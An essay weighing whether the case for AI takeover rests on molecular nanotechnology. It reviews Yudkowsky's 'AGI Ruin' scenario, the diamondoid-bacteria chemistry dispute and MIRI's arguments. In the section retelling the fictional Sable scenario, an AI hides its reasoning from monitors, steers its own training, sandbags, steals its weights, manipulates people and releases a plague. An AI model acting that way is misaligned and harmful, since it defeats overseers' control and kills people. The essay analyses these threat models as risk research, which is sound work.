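# Do Arguments for AI Takeover Depend on Nanotechnology?

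## What the nanotechnology scenario says and what it is meant to show

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over the world's future against human wishes. Anyone who thinks a takeover is likely has to explain how software, running on computers that people own and power, could overcome eight billion people and their armies. The best-known explanation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his story, the AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. Nobody has built such machines, and scientists disagree about whether anybody could.

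If the nanotechnology example fails, the argument might survive nearly intact, because the machines were only one picture of how a much cleverer opponent might win, and engineered diseases, robots or ordinary weapons would serve as well. It might also be much weaker, if nothing else would let an AI kill everyone without warning and then carry on without human workers. Yudkowsky has said that the argument does not rest on nanotechnology, but readers have had trouble with the example for years. *For FAI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong by a writer with some training in materials science, accepted for the sake of argument that smarter-than-human AI would be very hard to control. The writer still could not see why this one possible future got so much attention, and found that the breezy treatment of the physics set off "every crackpot alarm I have".

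The answer also affects how much warning people would have. If a takeover has to wait for large numbers of robots and factories, people will see those being built and have time to act, but they may see nothing if a few parcels from a laboratory are enough.

### The terms

An AI takeover and human extinction can each happen without the other. An AI might govern people without having killed anyone, and a plague might kill every human and leave no AI in charge.

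A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses the best human minds at practically every kind of thinking, including science, strategy and persuasion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes one way a superintelligence might arise, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. In his account, machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Each improvement would help them find the next, and they would soon far surpass human intelligence.

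Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of manufacturing things by placing atoms or molecules precisely where a design calls for them. It has little to do with the tiny particles and coatings that industry already sells as "nanotechnology". *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies*, a glossary from the Foresight Institute, which promotes the idea, defines the two machines that matter most here. An assembler guides chemical reactions by positioning molecules, and a replicator copies itself when it has raw materials and energy. The glossary also has an entry for the accident in which somebody builds self-copying devices that spread disastrously, so enthusiasts were familiar with the danger apart from any worry about AI.

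Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons found naturally in petroleum, the smallest of which is adamantane (C₁₀H₁₆). Nanotechnology's proponents use the word much more loosely. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* applies it to any stiff solid with a dense three-dimensional network of bonds, including diamond, carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and even sapphire. Yudkowsky uses this looser sense in his phrase "diamondoid bacteria", which later became the subject of a separate dispute. The phrase refers to imagined machines, not living bacteria. They would be about the size of a bacterium, a thousandth of a millimetre, and would copy themselves as bacteria do but be made of much stiffer material.

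### The scenario in "AGI Ruin"

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work) will kill everyone. Point 2 opens with the general claim that a sufficiently powerful mind with a reasonable channel to the outside world would not find it difficult to gain overwhelming capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. The nanotechnology story then illustrates this claim.

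In the scenario, the AI gets access to the internet and orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories. It pays or persuades a person who doesn't know who the client is to put them together. The proteins form a crude molecular-scale factory, which builds better machinery. That machinery makes the diamondoid bacteria, which run on sunlight and take their carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. The bacteria spread around the planet on the wind, enter human bloodstreams and hide there until a timer runs out and everybody dies within the same second.

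Yudkowsky says he chose this example because other people had already worked out in some detail what nanotechnology should be able to do at a minimum, and "those lower bounds are sufficient to carry the point". He argues that a human can describe a plan that would work, and that a superintelligence could find that plan or a better one, so people should expect to fare at least as badly as they would under that plan. The example sets a minimum for how effective a superintelligence's plan would be and does not forecast which plan it would use, so it is no objection that a real superintelligence would probably do something else.

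But this lower bound holds only if the plan humans describe would work. If its chemistry is impossible, the argument supports only what the next-best plan anyone can describe would achieve, which might be the same outcome, a slower one, or one that leaves survivors. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, introduces the passage as the "lower bound" scenario and then examines whether the technology could exist. A defender can answer that a superintelligence would find some method nobody has thought of. That may be true, but it is a different argument, which relies on a general belief about what intelligence can do rather than on the worked example.

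The case for this bound is theoretical. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the preliminary technical case in the book *Nanosystems* (1992), to which Yudkowsky regularly refers readers. The central technique is mechanosynthesis, in which a tool presses reactive atoms into place on a surface, forming chemical bonds by mechanical force. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose network of researchers who hope to build a working factory, lists the first experimental demonstration of controlled diamond mechanosynthesis as a goal not yet reached. It also quotes a 2006 review for the US National Research Council, whose committee knew of no verifiable experiments that would support reliable predictions about such systems.

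Even if the factory is possible, the bacteria may not be, and the scenario requires both. The Collaboration describes a desktop apparatus that somebody supplies with electricity, cooling and a feedstock such as natural gas or acetylene, and the chemistry inside it would probably need an ultra-high vacuum. A machine that lives outdoors on sunlight and air would have to work without any of these.

### Four jobs for one technology

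Nanotechnology does four separate jobs in the story, and because a single device does them all, it is easy to take them for one.

In the nanotechnology scenario, the machines kill everyone, which is much harder than killing most people. They drift on the wind into every person's bloodstream, so nobody escapes by living on a remote island or serving aboard a submarine.

In the scenario, the attack comes without warning because the preparations are small, the people who help do not know what they are helping with, and the machines stay hidden until a timer runs out. Nobody has a chance to cut the power, bomb a data centre or bargain with the AI.

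In the scenario, nanotechnology replaces human industry. AI systems run on chips and electricity, and for now people make the chips, mine the metals and repair the power lines. An AI that killed all these people would shut down soon afterwards unless something else could do their work. Machines that build copies of themselves out of air would remove this dependence on people. Yudkowsky made the point in an interview remark quoted by Mayer, a commenter on LessWrong. He asked listeners to picture an alien civilisation of a billion John von Neumanns (a mathematician famous for his genius) thinking at 10,000 times human speed and connected to the internet. At first they would get humans to do things for them, because this is probably the fastest way to begin. Once they had nanofactories they would not need the humans, and none of it "need be advertised to the world at large while it is happening".

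The scenario also unfolds quickly. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) called the AI's presumed goal "rapid infrastructure", meaning some way of acting on the physical world at large scale and high speed. Molecular nanotechnology fits because its basic operations are quick and because atoms are a ready supply of identical, precise parts, so a self-copying system can grow exponentially without waiting for anyone to manufacture components. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would need about a week from the moment it could solve protein folding (the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence). For a mind running a million times faster than a human one, Yudkowsky calculated, that week would amount to 19,500 years of thinking. In the scenario, this speed leaves no time for humans to respond or for a rival AI to appear.

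Yudkowsky's own writing shows that these roles are separable. The 2008 chapter allows more than once for "other rapid infrastructure" in place of nanotechnology. In a version of the story from around 2013, nobody dies. The superintelligence doesn't bother to earn money because it can arrange atoms into whatever it wants, so nanotechnology supplies industry and speed but not a means of killing. Even in "AGI Ruin", the general claim is about the AI becoming independent of human infrastructure, and mass death follows once it is independent.

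Separating these jobs matters because a substitute for nanotechnology may do one well and another badly. A disease can kill, and perhaps spread unnoticed for a while, but it cannot make computer chips. Automated factories can make chips, but they are large, they take time to build, and people would notice them. A substitute route (any path to takeover or extinction without molecular nanotechnology) has to do every job that the conclusion requires, using one technology or several.

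### Removing nanotechnology from three conclusions

We can test how much the argument depends on its example by assuming that molecular nanotechnology is unavailable, either because physics forbids it or because the AI could not develop it in time. We then ask whether the conclusion still follows, whether it is as probable, and whether it would come about at the same time. If removing nanotechnology defeats the conclusion or noticeably weakens it, the argument for that conclusion depends on nanotechnology. We can apply this test without first settling whether the chemistry would work.

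The answers may differ. A takeover might still be possible but come ten years later, and such a delay usually matters because people can use the time to detect the problem or correct the AI.

The test also needs a definite conclusion, but much of the debate is vague about what that conclusion is. People who say "AI could destroy us" may mean any of three outcomes, which have very different requirements.

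| Conclusion | Must everyone die? | Must it come without warning? | Must machines replace human industry? | Must it be fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the AI is to outlast the people it kills | Yes |
| Takeover by force | No | No, though surprise helps | In part: the AI could keep human workers | Faster than people can organise a defence |
| Gradual loss of control | No | No | Yes, but people and firms do it themselves | No |

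"AGI Ruin" describes sudden extinction, the outcome most exposed to the test because it relies on all four jobs at once. However, an AI that did not care about its own survival could kill everyone and let the power fail afterwards, so it would not need its own industry. Most arguments for takeover assume that the AI does care about surviving, because it has goals it wants to go on pursuing.

Taking over by force requires less than killing everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which misaligned systems (systems whose goals differ from what people want) act abruptly to gain a decisive strategic advantage, possibly after a period of deception. Such systems can win while billions of people are still alive, and they can pay or coerce some of those people to keep the power stations running. Without nanotechnology, they might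 have to wait until society had built enough robots and automated weapons to be worth seizing. Removing nanotechnology from the argument is therefore more likely to delay the predicted takeover than to rule it out, and how much it changes the odds depends on how well people use the extra time.

Gradual loss of control hardly involves nanotechnology. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they need human work. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that income. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human workers lose out to firms that do not, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their say over where the economy goes. In the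 harsher one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, and Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could plausibly end in extinction. No AI has to plot for any of this to happen, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes it as an unintentional risk that arises from many systems together, with no single defining event.

No step in the gradual account depends on nanotechnology, but the account has its own weaknesses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedbacks that make matters worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although history suggests there would be conflict and organised resistance. If Jedlička is right, gradual loss of control is less likely than its proponents suppose, and it would be just as unlikely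 if diamondoid bacteria were easy to make.

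## The dispute over "diamondoid bacteria", 2022–2023

Yudkowsky's lower bound depends on the plan behind it, so critics of the nanotechnology story first challenged its chemistry. The argument, much of it about terminology, ran for about eighteen months, mostly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

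### The phrase and the first objection

The earliest known use of "diamondoid bacteria" is a Twitter post by Yudkowsky from 15 September 2021, but the idea is older. Robert Freitas, one of the two leading theorists of the Nanofactory Collaboration, had already written about airborne replicators that would live on sunlight and atmospheric gases. He pointed out that such machines would grow slowly if they needed elements that are scarce in the air. He thought it very difficult, but possible in theory, to make one almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen.

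"AGI Ruin" brought the phrase to a much larger audience in June 2022. Sokolsky (2022) replied about a week later in *Contra EY*, remarking that Yudkowsky gives no timetable for the destruction of humanity, although he implies that it will come too fast for anyone to stop, and that he takes little interest in exactly how it would happen. Sokolsky questioned whether an AI could do it without trial and error. In the scenario, everything the AI designs works the first time somebody builds it. Human engineers develop major technologies by building something, finding out why it fails and trying again, and Sokolsky thought an AI would have to do the same.

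If that is right, the surprise attack is less plausible, because experiments require laboratories, equipment and people who might notice what they are working on. On this view, humans keep a strong advantage as long as only they can manipulate the physical world.

One commenter accepted that an AI would need a lot of trial and error but doubted that it would be as slow as people are, at least if people were helping it. A need for secrecy might slow it down. The commenter also thought that many different attacks, none of them certain to work alone, were more likely to overwhelm humanity than a single decisive weapon. Another reader objected that this was no longer Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns one undetectable attack with a high chance of success. The two arguments are easy to confuse, but objections to diamondoid bacteria count only against the one about a single attack.

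### titotal's investigation

The most thorough examination of the chemistry came in September 2023, when titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, published *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. A Google Scholar search for the exact phrase "diamondoid bacteria" found nothing, and an ordinary web search found a handful of pages, all by Yudkowsky or quoting him. The blogger thought coining the phrase was a serious mistake, because it sounds like an established scientific term and a reader who looks it up and finds nothing will conclude that somebody made it up. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the effective altruism movement, had already cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss AI risk altogether.

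There was, however, a real research programme on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, and most of the post is a history of it. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned first to show that a tool could place atoms on diamond, then to build complex structures under programmed control, run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. Its members expected to finish everything but the factory by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. They never got the funding they wanted, and as far as titotal could tell, every publication they listed was theoretical or computational.

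The blogger went through one of these papers as an example. It is about a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms, presses them onto a diamond surface and withdraws, leaving them behind. A tool this small cannot grip by friction, so it has to form a chemical bond with the carbon atoms and break that bond at the right moment. titotal compared this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away.

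In the calculations the carbon attached readily to the diamond, because the bonded arrangement had about 3 electronvolts less energy than the starting one. (Breaking one carbon–carbon bond takes a few electronvolts.) Pulling the tool off then took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply by force. But the carbon could also come away with the tool, and that took less energy than leaving it on the surface. When the researchers simulated the motion of the atoms, a tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found this hard to believe, since the atoms would always end up in the less favourable arrangement, but did not know enough about how such simulations handle mechanical force to say it was wrong.

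The same calculations showed a problem with running many tools at once. Two loaded tools that touched tip to tip would fuse, and a tool that touched the hydrogen atoms on a neighbour would pull them off and spoil what it was carrying. Keeping the tools apart might solve this, but it would weaken the idea of packing vast numbers of them into a factory.

Only one experimental team joined the Collaboration, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. He had written a detailed sceptical critique of Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in 2004 but approved of the research anyway. titotal wrote to ask what had become of the project, which started in 2008. Moriarty replied that the group had spent ten months on diamond and got "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images from an atomic force microscope, an instrument that scans a surface with a very fine tip. Without good images,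 nobody could tell whether an atom was in the right place.

Moriarty gave practical reasons for the failure. On silicon, an experimenter can restore a tip that has lost its shape by pressing it gently into the surface or applying a pulse of voltage. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a separate metal sample for repair and then back. Clean, flat silicon is also easy to prepare by heating it to around 1,200 °C and letting it cool, whereas good diamond surfaces take a lot of work. After about a year the group moved to silicon and did much better, producing a tiny switch that the microscope tip could flip by mechanical force, though the group did not deposit any atoms.

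One group's frustrating year is good evidence that diamond is hard to work with, but rather weak evidence that nobody could ever manage it. titotal drew only the first conclusion, calling the field "fairly dead" and praising the researchers for a good-faith attempt at something very hard. The blogger guessed that at the current rate of research, nanofactories would take at least 60 years to arrive, if they arrived at all, and would probably not be made of diamondoid. Machines based on DNA and proteins looked more promising, because living cells already show that such machinery can work.

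Moriarty also thought the world was a very long way from Yudkowsky's scenario. Nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure in the thirty-three years since IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms. Enthusiasts also had a poor forecasting record. titotal quoted Yudkowsky, who reported in 1999 that Drexler's rough date for the technology had been 2015, and whose own guess was 2010 at the latest.

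The 60-year figure is for human researchers working at the pace of 2023, who play no part in Yudkowsky's scenario. titotal discussed whether AI might speed up the work, but mainly over the following decade or so and assuming no intelligence explosion. Under those conditions, machine learning might help interpret microscope images and reduce the computing needed for some calculations, but people would still have to prepare samples and work out why experiments had failed. The post is shorter and more tentative on superintelligence. titotal expected slow experiments to hold back even a very advanced AI, and thought people would have a good chance of catching it in the attempt.

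### The million superintelligences

The first substantial comment on the post came from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, writing as kokotajlod. He conceded that ordinary human science probably would not produce Drexler's machines within our lifetimes, but said the important question had always been whether a million superintelligences could work out how to build them in a few years or less. He and titotal then put numbers on their disagreement, which participants in these arguments seldom do.

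| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose, self-copying nanofactory made of diamondoid is possible in principle | About 80% | 0–10% |
| A self-copying machine better than living things is possible in principle, in some material | 95%, for one dramatically more impressive and programmable than ordinary life | Above 95%, for one more impressive than bacteria and viruses |
| A million superintelligences would produce some very powerful nanofactory-like thing within a few years | About 50% | No figure, but probably not |
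| That thing would consist of diamondoid | About 5% | No figure |

Kokotajlo's estimates of 80% and 5% are consistent because they are for different claims. He thought there was an 80% chance that a diamondoid factory could exist at all, but only a 5% chance that superintelligences would actually build one, because he expected them to settle for an easier material that was good enough. So although he was defending Yudkowsky, he was nearly as doubtful as Yudkowsky's critic about the practical prospects of diamondoid.

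The two figures around 95% are for different claims. Kokotajlo was confident of a machine that dramatically surpassed life, while titotal was confident only of one that surpassed bacteria and did not know by how much it could. A commenter, Muireall, explained why the difference matters. Diamondoid parts appeal to designers because they are supposed to be stiff enough to work reliably with atomic precision. Softer machinery would behave much more like biology, with parts that drift into place, steps that succeed only some of the time, and systems for repair and recycling. A designer who gives up diamondoid can choose from far more materials but loses much of the reason to expect the result to outperform a microbe. Drexler's published calculations, on which Yudkowsky's lower bound rests, are mostly about stiff machinery.

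The real disagreement was over the 50%. Kokotajlo began with an extreme case, a galactic empire of superintelligences with a million years to work on the problem. Both of them thought such an empire would almost certainly succeed if success was possible. Kokotajlo then asked how much less would be enough, perhaps a solar system or a single planet. Nobody knows how much thinking, computing and experimenting the job requires, so he proposed spreading one's uncertainty over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He argued that a million superintelligences would get through many more of those orders of magnitude than humanity has so far, so it was plausible that they would get far enough to succeed.

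titotal thought the galaxy a misleading place to start, because it assumes the laboratories and supply lines that an AI on Earth would first have to build. Such an AI faced a dilemma. If it employed people in laboratories, the work would go at a human pace. If it wanted to do without them, it would need a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build and which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that he had never said the work would be covert, and that secrecy would probably make it significantly harder. People could serve as hands while the AI did the thinking, he added, and with an obedient nation to help, an automated laboratory might take less than a year or perhaps a couple of years. titotal asked whether nobody in this obedient nation would tip off the rest of the world, a question that Kokotajlo put aside for later.

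Kokotajlo's remark about secrecy concedes an important point to critics of the surprise attack in "AGI Ruin". His 50% estimate is for an open effort backed by a country's resources, so it offers little guidance on the version that relies on a few parcels and an unwitting assistant. Neither he nor titotal claimed that their figures were very reliable. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up the 50% and suspected that titotal was doing the same.

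They also disagreed about how many superintelligences to expect. Kokotajlo thought a million would probably exist by 2030, because anyone who could build one would have enough computing power to run many copies. titotal called that a very wild claim, did not expect so many in a lifetime, and doubted they would all cooperate if they existed.

Kokotajlo finally argued that a careful person in 1600 would have dismissed cars, aircraft and thinking machines on the same grounds, because the natural philosophers of the time had no way to build them. titotal replied that a person in 1600 who said those inventions were at least a hundred years away would have been right, and that for every great idea that worked, a hundred proved too expensive or impractical. Kokotajlo retorted that the sceptics of 1600 would have said five thousand years, because they would have looked at the current speed of progress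 and ignored that it was increasing. Both points are fair as far as they go. History supports the general expectation that research can speed up enormously, but it doesn't show which technologies will succeed.

### From "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded"

Yudkowsky joined the thread on 8 November 2023 and broadly endorsed the reply he was answering, apparently Kokotajlo's. He said he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond's carbon lattice mechanically. He wanted to keep the idea of small, tough, self-copying machines without committing to diamond.

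titotal thought the new name was worse. In a covalent bond, two atoms share electrons, and it is the commonest kind of bond in organic chemistry. Every living bacterium is full of them, so "covalently bonded bacteria" describes the bacteria we already have. The old phrase at least led a curious reader to the work on mechanosynthesis, and the new one led nowhere. When Kokotajlo suggested "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing" instead, titotal said that this would be vastly preferable, because it was vague in the same places as the belief it expressed.

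A few weeks later, titotal wrote a second post on the subject after discovering that Yudkowsky had been making a related claim for about fifteen years, including at a TED conference. Yudkowsky usually claimed that biology is weak because van der Waals forces, rather than covalent bonds, hold proteins together. Van der Waals forces are faint attractions between neighbouring molecules, which Yudkowsky likens to static cling. Covalent bonds are much stronger. Breaking one typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole, compared with around 10 for a hydrogen bond (a weaker attraction involving a hydrogen atom) and perhaps 0.4 to 4 for van der Waals forces.

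As a description of proteins, though, the claim is wrong. A protein is a long chain of amino acids joined by covalent bonds. The chain folds up and stays folded mainly because of hydrogen bonds and the tendency of oily parts to avoid water, though some proteins also have covalent cross-links. In one common folded shape, titotal counted roughly 90% covalent bonds and 10% hydrogen bonds. An organic chemist who checked the post agreed with its general point but considered the counting meaningless. The chemist noted that many proteins do keep their shape mainly through weaker forces. Load-bearing proteins, such as the collagen in tendons, have unbroken covalent strands running along their whole length.

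titotal worried most about the effect on readers. Anybody who knows some chemistry will hear "covalently bonded equivalents of biology" as nonsense and stop listening, while people who know none will carry on nodding. The movement would then be selecting for gullibility. A protein engineer in the comments was more forgiving, and took the static cling to be a loose but useful picture of how floppy proteins are.

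Yudkowsky answered that he had been talking about the weakest link. Steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape, and flesh likewise gives way at its weakest bonds. He was trying to get a general audience past the idea that being alive requires being soft. Evolution never found the stronger designs, he argued, because it can only make small changes that each help at once, whereas an engineer can change several parts together. Freely rotating wheels are rare in biology for this reason, since a wheel and its bearing are useless without each other. Diamond bones might need only three simultaneous changes. Yudkowsky did agree to retire one sentence, which described biology as relying on ionic bonds and static cling, because lignin, a tough component of wood, plainly contradicts it.

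The blogger bhauth then went through this answer line by line in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* (2023). Much of the reply concerns the word "strong", which covers several different properties. A large diamond is extremely hard but withstands a sudden blow less well than some protein materials. The strength of a perfect crystal is also a poor guide to the strength of an object big enough to hold, because real objects fail at cracks and flaws. Thin films of manufactured diamond broke under tensions of 230 to 410 megapascals, and bhauth judged carbon fibre stronger, cheaper and more reliable. Weak bonds can also add up, as in wood, where the forces between neighbouring fibres are individually weak but act over an area large enough to carry the load. Evolution often produced strength where it was useful, and spider silk can be stronger than steel of the same thickness.

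The more damaging objection concerned how biological machinery could make diamond. Growing a diamond means adding carbon atoms through highly reactive intermediate substances, and producing those takes extreme conditions that a cell cannot contain. Enzymes (the proteins that speed up reactions in living things) cannot keep the intermediates stable. In the comments, bhauth explained that the last bond is the hardest. Many reactions that join carbon atoms pass through a temporary double bond, and a carbon atom already fixed to three neighbours has no room to form one. A reader who had imagined enzymes building diamond step by step agreed that this would be very hard, but could still think of a few routes that might work. According to the objection, animals have bones of calcium phosphate because its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can transport them, not because evolution overlooked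 something better.

bhauth's chemistry applies precisely to the handover in "AGI Ruin" from soft, wet protein machinery to hard, dry diamondoid machinery. It does not rule out a rigid tool working in a vacuum, but then something has to supply the tool and the vacuum. An earlier post by bhauth, *grey goo is unlikely*, had argued more broadly against microscopic self-copying machines that beat life by working on some different principle. A machine that melts its building material, for example, would have to keep one spot hot and its surroundings cool, and heat spreads too fast at that scale. A machine made of something rare would struggle to find enough of it in the open, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria today.

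Even if Yudkowsky was right about strength, it is not clear how much his argument depended on it. He told titotal that small designed machines could kill people easily because they could rip through cell membranes. But parasites already get through flesh, and ordinary diseases kill without any hard parts. One reader of bhauth's post could not see why great physical strength should matter to an independent economy of tiny machines. Another reader, a physicist, thought the best engineered carbon material would be stronger than bone, but by less than a factor of ten, which is much less than the ratio of bond strengths would suggest.

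### What the dispute settled and what it left open

By the end of 2023 there was no serious doubt that "diamondoid bacteria" was Yudkowsky's own coinage for a machine that nobody had designed in detail, or that "covalently bonded" did not distinguish that machine from a living cell. titotal's account of the diamond experiments also stood. The description of the field as "fairly dead" did not hold up, because a private company had been doing some of the work out of public view. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, an announcement on the website of one of the company's scientists, the company began as Nanofactory Corporation, and the Canadian Bank Note Company acquired it in 2017.

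Its results appeared in 2026, with Freitas and his longtime collaborator Ralph Merkle among the authors. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on hydrogen-coated silicon, succeeding in 184 of 197 attempts at the basic step, then extended some of the pairs into four-carbon chains. On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind only about 54% of the time, as Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*. The simulated germanium tool had failed at this step of depositing carbon, though silicon is an easier surface than diamond. The work also required a high vacuum and a temperature four degrees above absolute zero, and the largest carbon pattern contained 18 atoms. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic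 account of the experiments, notes that they do not amount to a molecular assembler.

None of this shows what a superintelligence could do. The new experiments make titotal's 60-year figure look less secure, but they don't bring a self-copying machine that works outdoors noticeably closer. A reader who shares Kokotajlo's expectations about AI can accept all of titotal's findings and still give some powerful nanofactory a 50% chance.

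The participants also never agreed on whether nanotechnology matters to the case for AI takeover. Kokotajlo remarked in passing that if nanotechnology took the superintelligences ten years or more, they would probably have better ways of taking over the world, and he later denied that it had to come before a takeover. In titotal's view, a technology that arrives only after AI has defeated humanity has no bearing on whether AI can do so. Yudkowsky resisted a suggestion that he talk about pandemics instead, saying that a pandemic would not give an AI its own industry. He now proposed modified algae, rather than diamondoid bacteria, to provide that industry.

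Readers of bhauth's post disagreed on the same point. One wrote that the case for AI risk does not require nanotechnology, since a hostile AI could wait until society was full of robots it could take over. Another, faul_sname, replied that sceptics wanted evidence that an AI could make computer chips without giant supply chains or years of slow experiments, and that the story of a sudden takeover could hardly work without that ability.

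## The view that nanotechnology is only an illustration

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer to such readers in 2025, together with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill every human, and an online supplement responds to objections. In the supplement page *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they guess that a superintelligence would invent something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, but add that this guess "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book". They write that humanity would lose even if no single invention could win the conflict outright.

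Part of their case is the lower-bound argument from "AGI Ruin". Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Some plan for defeating humanity would work, and humans can already describe it.
2. A superintelligence plans at least as well as those humans do, so it could find that plan or a better one.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would want control and resources, and would use the best plan it could find.
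4. So a conflict with it would go at least as badly for humanity as the plan that humans can describe.

Nanotechnology is used only in step 1, as evidence that a workable plan exists. The reasoning would be just as valid with any other workable plan, though a slower or less deadly one would set a milder minimum.

*The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, describes a minimum for what AI could do without naming any invention. It describes a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, completing about two hundred years of science every week. MIRI expects them to beat us for the same reason that a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. Objections to diamondoid chemistry don't affect this argument, because it depends on the AI's intelligence rather than on any particular weapon. However, the argument doesn't establish how much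 anyone can invent by thinking alone.

MIRI concedes that waiting for experiments would slow such a nation down, but argues that a fast thinker can treat every experiment as engineers treat the launch of a space probe, planning carefully and running simulations so that few real tests are necessary. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, because they can run experiments and build things much faster than anything on a human scale. MIRI therefore predicts something close to nanotechnology, although its argument does not assume it.

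The other part of the case is a comparison with chess. Someone playing Stockfish, the leading chess program, can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. "That you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call", Yudkowsky and Soares write in a passage quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has likewise called the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people. If the comparison holds, asking exactly how an AI would win is like asking a beginner which move will beat them, and a wrong guess doesn't affect who wins. Unlike the lower-bound argument, which needs at least one good plan, the chess comparison doesn't depend on describing how the AI would win.

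### How Sable wins

The book does offer a takeover plan, told as a three-chapter story. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately gave the AI no general ability to build things atom by atom until after it has the upper hand.

In the story, as SuperSummary retells it, a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI named Sable and leaves it running overnight on 200,000 GPUs to work on hard mathematical problems. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when the book came out. Sable's reasoning drifts into a form that the company's monitoring systems cannot read, and Sable works out that it could achieve more without its constraints. It repeats certain thoughts so that the next round of training will build them into later copies. It also holds back from proving the Riemann hypothesis to avoid attracting attention.

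Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies begin to coordinate, steal the model file, and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 GPUs. Over the following months they earn and steal money, befriend lonely people, sabotage rival AI projects, promote robotics and gain access to biological laboratories. Sable cannot reach some military AI projects, and it still needs people to keep its computers running. It therefore designs a contagious virus that causes cancer about a month after a mild illness, which lets it choose whom to save.

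A tenth of humanity is dead within six months. Every GPU in the world is running a version of Sable to design cures. So many workers have died that nobody resists automation any longer, and factories begin making humanoid robots to replace them.

Tiny self-copying factories appear only in the last chapter, three years after Sable left the laboratory. Sable comes to understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself, and quickly becomes a superintelligence. After about a week of experiments, it has artificial ribosomes, improved versions of the machinery that builds proteins in living cells. It uses these to build self-copying machines, as strong as diamond, from elements in the air. The remaining people die soon afterwards, perhaps because the superintelligence kills them deliberately, or because its industry boils the oceans or blocks out the sun.

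So the story does, as claimed, show a takeover that doesn't depend on nanotechnology. By the time nanotechnology arrives, robots run much of the infrastructure and humanity is in no position to resist. Extinction is less clear, because the last humans die only after nanotechnology exists, and the story doesn't show the plague and the robots killing everyone without it. Replacing nanotechnology as the means of takeover also makes the takeover somewhat less plausible and less of a surprise to humanity. Instead of one speculative technology, the story has an unprecedented virus, robots that can keep an industrial economy going, and a public that hands all its computers to one AI in the middle of a disaster. The process takes three years, and everybody can see that something terrible is happening, even if they blame the wrong culprit.

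In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call this version "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario"; they did not choose it for being the most likely. They think it entirely plausible that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, in which case the story could have gone almost directly from its opening to the final chapter. They left out this leap because readers would have found it harder to believe. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they describe the last chapter, including its molecular nanotechnology, as their best guess about what is physically possible.

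### A technology "at least as powerful"

Yudkowsky and Soares spend most of the supplement's page on nanotechnology arguing that such machines are possible and that a superintelligence could probably build them. They start from living things. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and many strains double their numbers in ten to twenty hours, though one recent strain takes just over two. They treat what algae can do as a minimum that a good engineer could surpass. They also repeat the comparison between the forces in proteins and static cling, which titotal had criticised in 2023, though they now acknowledge in a footnote that a protein's backbone is covalent.

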